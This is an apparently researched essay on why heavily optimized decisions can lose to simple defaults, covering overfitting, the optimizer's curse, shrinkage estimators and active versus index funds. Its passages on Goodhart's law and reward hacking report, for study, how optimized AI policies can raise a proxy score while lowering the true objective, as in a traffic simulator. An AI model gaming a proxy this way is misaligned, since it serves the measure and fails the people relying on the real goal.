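# Where Heavy Optimization Loses to Simple Default Policies, and What It Implies for AI

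## What does it mean for optimization to lose to a default?

Optimizing a decision means searching for the option that scores best on some measure. In several fields, this search has produced worse results than a simple rule that nobody tuned. An early example comes from graduate admissions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted how faculty would rate 111 students from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. Weights fitted to half of the students gave predictions that correlated .38 with the ratings, while weighting the three measures equally gave a correlation of .48.

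Equal weighting is a default policy, meaning a rule fixed in advance with few or no quantities fitted to the data at hand. Splitting savings evenly among the available funds is another. The true objective is what the decision-maker wants, which in admissions is something like a good career. As Dawes pointed out, nobody can measure that for twenty years, so the faculty ratings served as a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. A result is out of sample if, like the .38, it comes from data or conditions that played no part in choosing the policy. The best-fitting weights for the whole group reached .54, but the same ratings were used both to fit those weights and to evaluate them.

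Optimization pressure means how hard a search has selected for the score. One can gauge it by the number of candidates compared, by the number of quantities fitted, or by how far the chosen behaviour has moved from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance in AI work is the KL divergence. Take the base distribution, the spread of actions that the default would produce. Draw an action from the optimized policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under that policy than under the base, and average over many draws:

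KL = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the base. Identical policies are at distance 0. A policy that always takes an action which the default takes one time in a hundred is at ln 100, or about 4.6, and a policy that takes an action the default never takes is infinitely far away.

### Overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off

Fitted weights can predict worse than unfitted ones because of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data that do not recur. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*. They generated 100 points from the line y = 2x, for x between 0 and 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a straight line, which has two coefficients, and a tenth-degree polynomial, which has eleven. The polynomial passed closer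 to the 100 points but predicted new points worse. With eleven coefficients, it could bend toward individual points, and much of what it fitted was noise.

The standard analysis imagines drawing many fresh data sets and refitting each time. The expected squared error of a prediction then splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + σ².

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the prediction varies from one data set to the next, and σ² is the noise in the new observation, which no method removes. For a least-squares fit with p coefficients and N points, the variance part averages σ²p/N over the inputs used in the fit. In the example, that is .02 for the line and .11 for the polynomial. A simple rule has low variance, but it is biased wherever it cannot match the shape of the true relationship.

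More data favors the more flexible model, because variance shrinks as N grows and bias does not. Mehta and colleagues repeated the exercise with points generated from a tenth-degree polynomial. With 100 noisy points, the line still predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, even though the curve had the correct form. The line's advantage was greatest beyond x = 1, outside the range of the fitted points, so extrapolation accounts for part of it. With 10,000 points, the tenth-degree curve predicted clearly better across the whole range, but it failed quickly beyond about x = 1.05.

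Equal weights are the extreme case, since no weights are fitted and so fitting adds no variance. Dawes estimated that fitted weights start to outperform equal weights at perhaps 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The admissions result is right around that threshold, because half of the 111 students divided among three predictors is about 18 cases per predictor.

### Three results that are often run together

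Suppose a default portfolio returns 5 percent a year, and a tuned portfolio was forecast to return 9 percent but returns 7. The tuned portfolio missed its forecast but still beat the default. If lighter tuning would have returned 8 percent, then the portfolio was tuned too much, but it still did better than the default. It loses to the default only if it returns less than 5 percent. People cite all three outcomes as evidence that optimization backfires, but the first is a reason to discount the forecast and the second is a reason to stop tuning earlier, and neither is a reason to prefer the default.

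The same confusion surrounds Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form and work out examples. In their model, an option's score is its true value plus a gap, and optimizing means keeping only the options that score above a threshold m, then raising m.

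Let the true value and the gap be independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances a and b. As the threshold m rises, the average true value of the options scoring above it approaches m · a/(a+b). If a is twice b, their true value averages about two-thirds of their score at high thresholds. Among these options, the correlation between score and true value falls toward zero as m rises. But the default never wins in this benign form, because a higher threshold still raises the average true value, while an option picked at random is worth 0 on average.

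In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, true values average 1 across all options, the gap has a heavy tail (extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution), and large gaps tend to go with low true values. Raising m now selects for large gaps, and the average true value of the remaining options falls toward 0, below the average of 1 from choosing at random.

None of these labels refers to a default. In the weak form, the true value stays below its maximum but may end above or below what a simple rule would have achieved. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this comparison in its definition of reward hacking, the AI research term for doing well on a proxy and badly on the true objective. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking then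 occurs if optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a language model whose answers are mediocre but still better than the base policy's has not hacked its reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected return can never lower the true expected return. It proves that, when all randomized policies are allowed, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. So nearly any useful proxy allows some change that improves the score and damages the goal. Whether an optimizer makes enough such changes to end below the default is a separate and more practical question.

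### Two ways to lose, and four causes

An optimizer can do worse than the default because the option it selects may score well on the data used to choose it but worse on new data. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, observed this in automated searches for "scaffolds", programs that arrange several calls to a language model to answer one question. Each search kept the scaffold that scored best on competition mathematics problems from 2024. On the 2025 problems, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy dropped by more than 10%, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The newer problems were probably harder, since the majority vote also lost about 5%, so bad selection explains only part of the drop. But when Gideoni and colleagues re-tested the most promising candidates more times before choosing,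 they got a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote.

Alternatively, the score can rise, even on new data, while the true objective falls. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When training optimized speed alone, the correlation broke down, and total commuting time was longer than under a policy that imitated human drivers.

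More data and more skill fix the scaffold problem but not the traffic problem, where the speed measurements were already correct. They can make the traffic problem worse, because a more capable optimizer pushes further into the region where higher speed no longer means a shorter commute. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, the damage grows with every increase in the threshold. One therefore has to know which failure has occurred before recommending a larger sample or a better algorithm.

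Four causes are candidates in any given case:

- Noise: the estimates contain random error, so the option with the highest estimate has usually been lucky as well as good (the optimizer's curse).
- Overfitting: the policy has adjusted itself to accidents of its data or training conditions.
- A wrong model or proxy: the assumptions behind the search are false, or the score leaves out something that matters.
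- Adversarial adaptation: other agents notice the policy and change their behaviour in ways that reduce its value.

Noise and overfitting mostly produce scores that fall sharply on new data. A wrong proxy produces good scores but bad outcomes. A wrong model or an adapting opponent can cause either problem, and more data from the old conditions will not reveal an opponent who has yet to react.

### What a fair comparison needs

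A result showing that one method beat another means little if the losing method was poorly set up. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 60 had used a weak baseline. A common mistake was to compare the speed of an approximate learned solver with that of a standard solver running at much higher accuracy, even though the standard solver also runs faster at lower accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. They chose mainly highly cited papers, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

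A baseline that is too simple can also exaggerate the advantage of complex methods. On 556 data sets, *Don't dismiss logistic regression* reports an average score of .87 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, against .81 for a bare logistic regression, a standard weighted formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The study also examines how much of the gap a more sensible regression would close. When a default has nothing to tune, a fair comparison instead requires naming it before the results are in, because picking the best of twenty simple rules afterwards is also optimization.

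The test data must not be used to choose between methods. Mehta and colleagues warn that even selecting the relevant variables before splitting the data can lead to wrong conclusions. They add that a method chosen for its test results will probably perform slightly worse in practice than the test suggested. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) describes how reusing one test set makes the problem worse, because methods are gradually fitted to patterns peculiar to that set.

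A comparison should also count the resources each method needs. A learned solver has to save enough computation to make up for generating its training data and for the training itself, which McGreivy and Hakim note that speed comparisons leave out. Expert knowledge is easier to overlook. Gideoni and colleagues ran one elaborate search program on a circle-packing problem. It reached the best published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If they had compared the program using the hints with a rival method using the minimal prompt, the benefit of the hints would have looked like the result of better search.

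Even careful analysts can change which method wins through defensible choices about how to compare them. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival and recomputed the ranking under 288 defensible combinations of data sets, performance measure, treatment of missing results and averaging rule. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second under at least one combination, and ten came last or nearly last under another. The choice of performance measure and data sets affected the ranking most.

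A dispute of this kind is ongoing in genetics. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that large pretrained models have lost to simple linear baselines in many benchmarks for predicting how altering one gene affects the others, but that they do better on the measures used in newer benchmarks. The review does not settle the dispute and advises choosing the measure by the intended use, which amounts to asking what the true objective is.

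### Why a collection of upsets cannot show how often defaults win

Researchers who propose a new method sometimes search for a data set on which it beats the old ones. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) identifies this practice as a source of over-optimism. Collecting cases where simple rules win introduces the opposite selection bias. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) cite a series of studies in which a heavy method's published advantage shrank against a carefully built simple baseline. They develop a deliberately small toolkit themselves, and they limit their claim to software engineering optimization problems with tabular data. They would not expect it to carry over to text generation, vision or speech.

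Such cases can show that a default sometimes wins and help identify the conditions under which it does. Estimating how often it wins requires a sample chosen without regard to the outcome. *Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) came closer to this by comparing the two methods on 243 real data sets, with a design borrowed from clinical trials. The random forest was more accurate on about 69% of the data sets, and its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher on average across all of them. Logistic regression is itself a fitted model, however, so the study compares a complex method with a simpler one and does not estimate how often true defaults win. Dawes's own table also includes a case in which equal weights lost. For 861 psychiatric patients, predictions from 11 test scores correlated .46 with the later diagnosis when the weights were fitted and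 only .34 when they were equal.

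## Why does the best-looking option disappoint?

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth 0.

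The general proof is short. Let Vᵢ be the true value of option i, Uᵢ its unbiased estimate, and i* the option with the highest estimate. Holding the true values fixed,

E[Uᵢ*] = E[max Uᵢ] ≥ max E[Uᵢ] = max Vᵢ ≥ E[Vᵢ*].

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The last holds because no choice can be worth more than the best option. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same step to show that a decision fitted to a sample looks better on that sample than it is, which connects the curse to overfitting.

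The disappointment is smaller when the options differ a lot, because noise then rarely changes which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three evenly spaced options. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation.

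Averaging over many decisions does not remove the overestimate, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out for decision trees in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Suppose a planner makes a thousand choices, each between two equally good options, again with noise of 1. On average, the chosen option looks about 0.56 better than it is. The average over all thousand choices is too high by the same amount, because the bias goes in the same direction each time. Gelman adds that the curse is the inflated forecast, and that it does not mean the choices were bad.

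### How much of a high estimate is luck

Judging the choices themselves requires a model of the true values as well as of the noise. Let the true values V come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each estimate be U = V + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The estimates then have variance 1 + σ², and the expected true value of an option with estimate U is

E[V | U] = U / (1 + σ²).

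If σ is 1, half of any high estimate is luck. The formula also holds for the winner, because the selection uses only the estimates. Now let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the winner looks worth m·√(1+σ²) and is worth m/√(1+σ²). For the best-looking of 100 options, this gives:

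| Noise σ | Looks worth | Is worth | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 0.49 | 12.3 |

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of randomized experiments, points out that researchers have measured the curse in different ways. Some compare the winning estimate with the winner's own true value, which gives a gap of 1.77 when σ is 1. Others compare it with the value of the truly best of the 100 options, which is 2.51, so the gap is 1.04. The decision-maker actually gives up about 0.7, the difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one, and the rest of the disappointment comes from a forecast that was too high.

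### When disappointment becomes a loss

In this model, noise alone does not make the optimizer do worse than a random pick, and each added option still raises the expected value of its choice. The same is true of the benign form of Goodhart's law.

The optimizer loses only against a better alternative, such as a safe default with a known value of 0.5. With σ at 5, the best-looking of 100 options is worth 0.49, so the default wins, but about 113 options would be enough to close the gap. A value of 0.5 is also higher than that of about 69% of the options, so whoever set the default already knew something about them.

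Search costs can make searching worse than the default even when the noise is moderate. Suppose σ is 1 again and each estimate subtracts 0.013 from the payoff. Evaluating 100 options reduces the payoff by 1.3 and leaves a net 0.47, which is below the default. Evaluating only ten leaves 0.96, so a shorter search is better than either the full search or the default.

Auctions turn disappointment into loss more directly, because bidders pay according to their estimates. Economists studied this effect, called the winner's curse, before the optimizer's curse had a name. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while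 groups of three or four made part of the predicted profit, which fits the tendency of the highest estimate to rise with the number of bidders. The Alaskan gap is weaker evidence, because it shows that the winners were far more optimistic than their rivals but not whether they lost money. Bidders can also protect themselves by bidding below their estimates, so the size of the loss depends on strategy as well as noise.

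The result that more options always help depends on the normal distribution. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) describes a model in which performance is still skill plus noise, but the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall as selection continues. Heavy-tailed errors in the scores used to train AI systems raise a similar concern.

### Uneven noise favours the worst-measured options

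So far, all the estimates have been equally noisy. Suppose an analyst measures 50 options carefully (σ = 1) and another 50 roughly (σ = 5), and true values have the same distribution in both groups. The best-looking carefully measured option has an estimate of about 3.2 and a true value of 1.59, while the best-looking roughly measured one has an estimate of about 11.5 and a true value of 0.44.

An optimizer that compares raw estimates will almost always choose a roughly measured option and get 0.44. It would get 0.49 if all 100 measurements were rough. Better data on half of the options makes the outcome slightly worse because the optimizer is then effectively searching only the other 50. Ignoring the rough group would more than triple the result. Mean-variance portfolios, which set their weights from estimated returns and risks, are prone to the same error.

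With uneven noise, the optimizer loses to a default of 0.5 by a clear margin, unlike in the equal-noise case. It also loses to a cruder optimizer that compares fewer options. Uneven noise is common in practice. Estimates for a new drug, an untested supplier or a speculative project usually have larger errors than estimates for an established alternative.

### The reply that a proper optimizer corrects for its own uncertainty

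The main objection to blaming optimization is that these losses come from taking raw estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. The analyst specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, and describes how noisy the estimates are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's posterior mean, its expected value given the estimates, and ranks the options by posterior mean. This is a form of shrinkage because it pulls noisy estimates toward a prior value.

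If the prior and the noise model are correct, using the posterior mean as the forecast removes the optimizer's curse. The posterior mean is by definition an option's expected value given the estimates, and this still holds for the chosen option because the estimates determine the choice. Results will still vary, but they will not fall short of the forecast on average.

In the worked example, shrinkage means dividing each estimate by 1 + σ², where σ is the noise in that estimate. In the mixed group, the best careful estimate shrinks from 3.2 to 1.59 and the best rough one from 11.5 to 0.44, so the analyst now picks the careful one. When all 100 estimates have noise of 5, the analyst divides by 26 and keeps the safe default unless the top estimate exceeds 13. The top estimate exceeds 13 about 42% of the time, and the policy is worth about 0.53, more than either the default or the uncorrected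 search. An optimizer with correct beliefs cannot do worse on average than a default that is among its options, because it can always choose the default.

When the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the searched options. It only corrects the forecast and the comparison with the default. A team that must pick one of 100 such options, with no outside alternative, will make the same choice with or without shrinkage, but shrinkage will give it a more realistic forecast of the result.

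The correction's accuracy depends on the prior and the noise model. Suppose the noise is really 5 and the analyst believes it is 1. The analyst divides 12.8 by 2, expects 6.4, rejects the default of 0.5 and gets 0.49. The opposite mistake is worse here. If the noise is 1 and the analyst believes it is 5, the top estimate of 3.55 shrinks to 0.14, so the analyst takes the default and gives up an option worth 1.77.

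### James-Stein estimation

In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinking helps even with a poor prior guess. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result and test it. Take k raw estimates X₁ to Xₖ of true values θ₁ to θₖ, with k at least 3 and independent normal noise of variance 1. Pick any guess μ in advance, let S = Σ(Xᵢ − μ)², and replace each estimate with

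μ + (1 − (k−2)/S) · (Xᵢ − μ).

If the estimates lie close to the guess, S is small and they shrink a lot. If they lie far away, they barely move. The raw estimates have a total expected squared error of k. The James-Stein estimates have at most

k − (k−2)² / (k − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μ)²),

which is below k whatever the true values are. A perfect guess brings the total down to 2, while a terrible guess wastes most of the benefit without causing harm. The formula also has a Bayesian reading. If the true values have variance τ² around μ, then (k−2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1+τ²), the fraction by which a Bayesian who knew τ² would shrink. The data themselves reveal how far to shrink.

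Efron and Morris applied a version of the method to 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 attempts in 1970 to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage moved each estimate 79% of the way toward the group's average. The total squared error, measured on a scale that makes the noise roughly equal across players, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved.

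One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom an optimizer would have picked. Clemente started at .400, shrinkage predicted .290, and he finished the season at .346, so the raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunken one .056 too low. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error over all the estimates, but an optimizer's result depends mostly on the top one. For a single unusual player, shrinkage can have an expected squared error up to about k/4 times that of the raw estimate, where k is the number of players. Efron and Morris therefore also tried a cap on how far any estimate may move. The cap cut the worst-case ratio for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the overall reduction in error.

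In another of their data sets, shrinkage changed a ranking. They estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador from samples of very different sizes. The highest raw rate was 29% above expectation, but that estimate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut the city's excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The new top city had a raw excess of 21% with a standard deviation of only 4 points, so shrinkage reduced its excess only slightly, to 19%.

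### Can anyone correct for noise of unknown size?

James and Stein assumed that the noise variance is known. In the baseball example, the number of attempts determines it. If the variance is unknown, the estimates alone may not be enough to tell how much to shrink them. Estimates with variance 26 could come from true values with variance 1 and noise with variance 25, or equally well from true values with variance 25 and noise with variance 1. The top estimate of 12.8 shrinks to 0.49 in the first case and to 12.3 in the second.

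Measuring every option twice can settle the matter if the errors are independent, because only true differences make the two sets of estimates agree. Genetics offers another route. Researchers there test huge numbers of DNA variants, and the sampling error of each estimate is known. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a correction based on Tweedie's formula,

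E[μ | z] = z + d/dz log p(z),

where z is an estimate divided by its standard error, μ is the corresponding true effect, and p is the density of all the estimates together. The formula contains no prior. With enough variants, researchers can estimate p from the data and read off the correction.

Charity evaluation lacks the repetition and the known errors, and analysts disagree about what that implies. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts that the method may work very well for an organization with long records of its estimates and results. But most charitable programmes lack rigorous measurements of their impact, and Smith argues that ignorance about them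 is not a probability distribution.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) takes a position between the two, adjusting model inputs by judgment without a formal prior. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes by 10% a year, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. It takes the better-established effect of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. GiveWell rejected critic Noah Haber's proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each estimate, because it had already adjusted the inputs for its doubts. It concedes that it cannot check whether its adjustments are right, because it rarely observes the true effects.

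Smith's objection is strong against any claim to have removed the curse, but it does not justify leaving the estimates uncorrected. Taking them at face value means assuming they contain no noise, which is the least plausible assumption available. A percentile rule can also fail. In the mixed example above, the 20th percentile of the raw estimate is about 2.3 for the careful winner and 7.3 for the rough one, so the rule would still choose the wrong option.

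### Errors that fresh data does not remove

A common safeguard is to choose an option using one half of the data and evaluate it on the other half. This works when the errors are independent noise, because the luck that helped an option win on the first half does not carry over to the second. It can fail when the evaluation relies on a model to predict what would have happened under decisions that nobody made. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers in a leading management journal evaluated their proposed policies with such a model, and 35 of them used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

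They give an example with no noise and unlimited data. An outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, peaks just before the maximum treatment, and then plunges to zero. A straight line fitted to these data is accurate almost everywhere. If the peak is at 98% of the maximum, the line's typical error is about 8% of the peak outcome. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks the maximum treatment, where the predicted outcome is 99% of the peak and the actual outcome is zero. Picking a treatment size at random would yield half the peak outcome on average. The optimizer does lose to a default here, because its model is wrong, and refitting the line on new data would give the same line.

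Shrinkage can also produce false gains. Bastani and colleagues imagine two cities, one of which received nearly all past refugees. A refugee's chance of finding work depends on a personal trait, not on the city. The data cannot distinguish the trait's general effect from an effect specific to the popular city, so ridge regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero, divides the effect between the two. The fitted model then wrongly predicts that matching people to cities by this trait will raise employment. A second model fitted to fresh data makes the same error, so it appears to confirm the gain.

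Bastani and colleagues also built a larger simulation with 43 locations, modelled on refugee resettlement in the United States. No assignment in it could change expected employment, yet the standard method estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real resettlement data had reported gains of 22% to 75%, so the method could produce gains of that size where none exist. A sounder check counts only the people whose actual, random placement matched the proposed one, and gives more weight to rare placements. This check is unbiased, but with 43 locations few people match, so the result is very noisy. After Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the research teams behind two of the published studies, one team produced new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, and these did establish gains.

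## Why are index funds and equal-weight portfolios hard to beat?

Index funds and equal-weight portfolios are hard to beat for different reasons. An index fund holds the securities on a published list in proportion to their market value. Professional managers who pick stocks or bonds to beat it lose mainly because they compete with one another and charge fees for doing so. An equal-weight portfolio follows the 1/N rule, which splits the money equally among a fixed set of N assets. Investors who instead compute the best weights from past returns lose mainly because of estimation error, the gap between a quantity's true value and the value inferred from limited data.

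### Active funds against the index

The economist William Sharpe set out the logic of the first contest in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). Passive investors hold every security in the market in proportion to its value, and active investors are everyone else. If passive investors own a share p of the market, then

market return = p · (passive return) + (1 − p) · (active return).

Before costs, passive investors earn the market return by definition, so active investors as a group must earn it too, whatever share of the market is passive. Research and trading cost money, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passively managed one. This argument doesn't depend on how skilled the managers are.

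Sharpe's argument does not settle how mutual funds perform, because they hold only part of the actively managed money. They could beat the market as a group if private investors and hedge funds did worse. Index funds also trade more than Sharpe's passive investors, because they must buy when companies issue shares or join the index, and active traders can profit by selling to them.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large US companies, compares funds with its own indexes twice a year. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of active US large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Conditions should have helped these funds, because managers could have gained by holding a few smaller stocks. The S&P 500 rose 10%, while the company's index of small firms rose 24%. Managers did better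 in some other markets, with only 38% of emerging-market funds trailing their index and the same average across bond categories. Half-year figures depend heavily on which securities outside the benchmark happened to rise.

Active funds do worse over longer periods. Morningstar (2026) compares them with the average result of real index funds, not with an index. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25% of active funds survived and beat that average, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026). The rate was 45% for bond funds but 5% for funds that buy large, fast-growing US companies. Fees mattered, as we would expect from Sharpe's arithmetic. Among the cheapest fifth of active funds, 33% succeeded, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

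Past returns are an unreliable guide to which funds will do well next. Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, found that none of the large-cap funds in the top quarter in 2022 stayed there in both of the next two years. By luck alone, 25% would have stayed each year, or 6.25% over both years. Of the funds above the median in 2022, 9% stayed above it, against 25% by luck. Di Gioia and colleagues take this as evidence that success is mostly luck, but pure luck would not produce rates so far below chance. A likelier reason is that different investment styles do well in different years. Funds that held up when the market fell in 2022 were badly placed for the rise that followed. Among funds holding intermediate investment-grade bonds, 17% stayed in the top quarter, well above chance.

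### Are the scorecards fair?

The finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that S&P's scorecard is too negative. In a study summarized in the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), they make three changes to S&P's method. They judge a closed fund by its results before it closed, while S&P counts every closed fund as a loser. They also weight funds by their assets and compare them with index funds that people can buy. Over the five years to 2024, these changes raise the share of money that beat the default from 15% to 43% for US equities and from 46% to 86% for high-yield bonds.

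In The Daily Upside's *Have We Been Looking at Active Performance All Wrong?*, Riley says that S&P calculates its figures correctly but that they fit investors' decisions poorly. How well they fit depends on the decision. Weighting funds by assets shows how the average invested dollar fared, while counting them equally shows the odds for someone who picks a fund at random. The two differ because larger funds have done better. Morningstar found that in 16 of 20 categories, the average dollar in active funds earned more than the average active fund.

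The objection about closed funds is weaker, because a fund that disappears has usually done badly. Di Gioia and colleagues report that 25% of the worst-performing quarter of US equity funds merged or closed within five years, against 7% of the best quarter. The choice of benchmark can't explain the whole gap either, because Morningstar compares active funds with real index funds and still finds a ten-year success rate of 25%. The benchmark probably matters most for high-yield bonds, which are so expensive to trade that an index fund falls well short of its index.

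Both sides have money at stake. The Investment Adviser Association's Active Managers Council supported the study, and S&P earns fees from funds that track its indexes. Even with all three changes, 57% of the money in active US equity funds was in funds that failed to beat the default. The critique shows that active bond funds can be a sensible choice, and it makes the loss in US stocks look much smaller.

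### Skilled managers and ordinary returns

A manager can be skilled without making investors any richer. Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measure skill by the money a fund extracts from the market:

value added = fund size · (return before fees − benchmark return).

Their example is Peter Lynch, who managed Fidelity's Magellan fund and added more value per month even as his percentage margin over the benchmark fell. In his first five years, he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, which is $0.8 million a month. In his last five years, the margin was only 0.2% a month, but the fund grew to over $10 billion, so he was extracting more than $20 million a month.

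Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average active US fund added about $2 million in value a year, and that differences in value added between funds lasted for up to ten years. About half of the value came from diversification and the rest from picking stocks and timing the market. Yet after fees, investors did no better or worse than in Vanguard index funds. The average difference was +0.03% a month when all funds counted equally and −0.01% when weighted by size, and neither figure was statistically different from zero.

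Competition among investors explains how both findings can be true. When a manager does well, investors add money until the fund is so large that the manager's good ideas raise its return by no more than the fee. The manager collects the gain as fees on a bigger fund, and investors earn roughly the index's return.

### Why index funds need active investors

The index is a good default only because other people are optimizing. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders can pay to learn something about what an asset will pay out. Those who don't pay can still watch the price, which moves when informed traders buy or sell. Random changes in supply also move the price, so it reveals only part of what the informed traders know.

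As more traders pay for information, the price reflects more of it, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The number of informed traders settles when that advantage just covers the cost of the information, c. If prices reflected all information, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then have no information to reflect.

An index fund buys at these prices without paying for the research behind them. If index funds became so popular that little research was done, prices would drift further from their true values and research would become profitable again. So the success of index funds so far doesn't show that they would do equally well if everyone used them. The model also doesn't specify how much research is enough, so we can't use it to tell whether indexing has already gone too far.

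### How mean-variance optimization magnifies errors

The second contest needs no rival traders. Harry Markowitz introduced mean-variance optimization in 1952 as a way to get the most expected return for a given amount of risk. The investor first estimates each asset's expected return above that of cash, collected in a list μ, and then a table Σ of how much the assets vary and how far they move together. The best weights w maximize

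w′μ − (γ/2) · w′Σw,

where w′μ is the portfolio's expected return, w′Σw is its variance, and γ says how much the investor dislikes risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (1/γ) · Σ⁻¹μ.

If μ and Σ were known, these weights would also maximize the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above cash divided by the standard deviation. But μ and Σ have to be estimated, and 25 assets require 350 estimates, namely 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

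Small errors in estimated returns can make the formula choose a much worse portfolio. Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 5% above cash, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio is half of each, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.26. If the investor estimates the returns as 6% and 4% but gets the standard deviations and correlation right, the formula puts 240% of the money into the first asset, funded in part by borrowing and selling shares of the second worth 140% (short selling). The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 but gets 0.19.

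The optimizer overreacts because the two assets look like near substitutes, so a small difference in return seems to offer a nearly safe profit. The error in the estimates is also smaller than usual. The estimated difference is only 2 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between the two average returns is 2.8 points with ten years of data. The investment researcher Richard Michaud called the method "error maximization", and Pav (2018) repeats the phrase in *Bounds on Portfolio Quality* to explain why practitioners seldom use the method unmodified. The problem resembles the uneven-noise version of the optimizer's curse.

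### Testing the optimizers against 1/N

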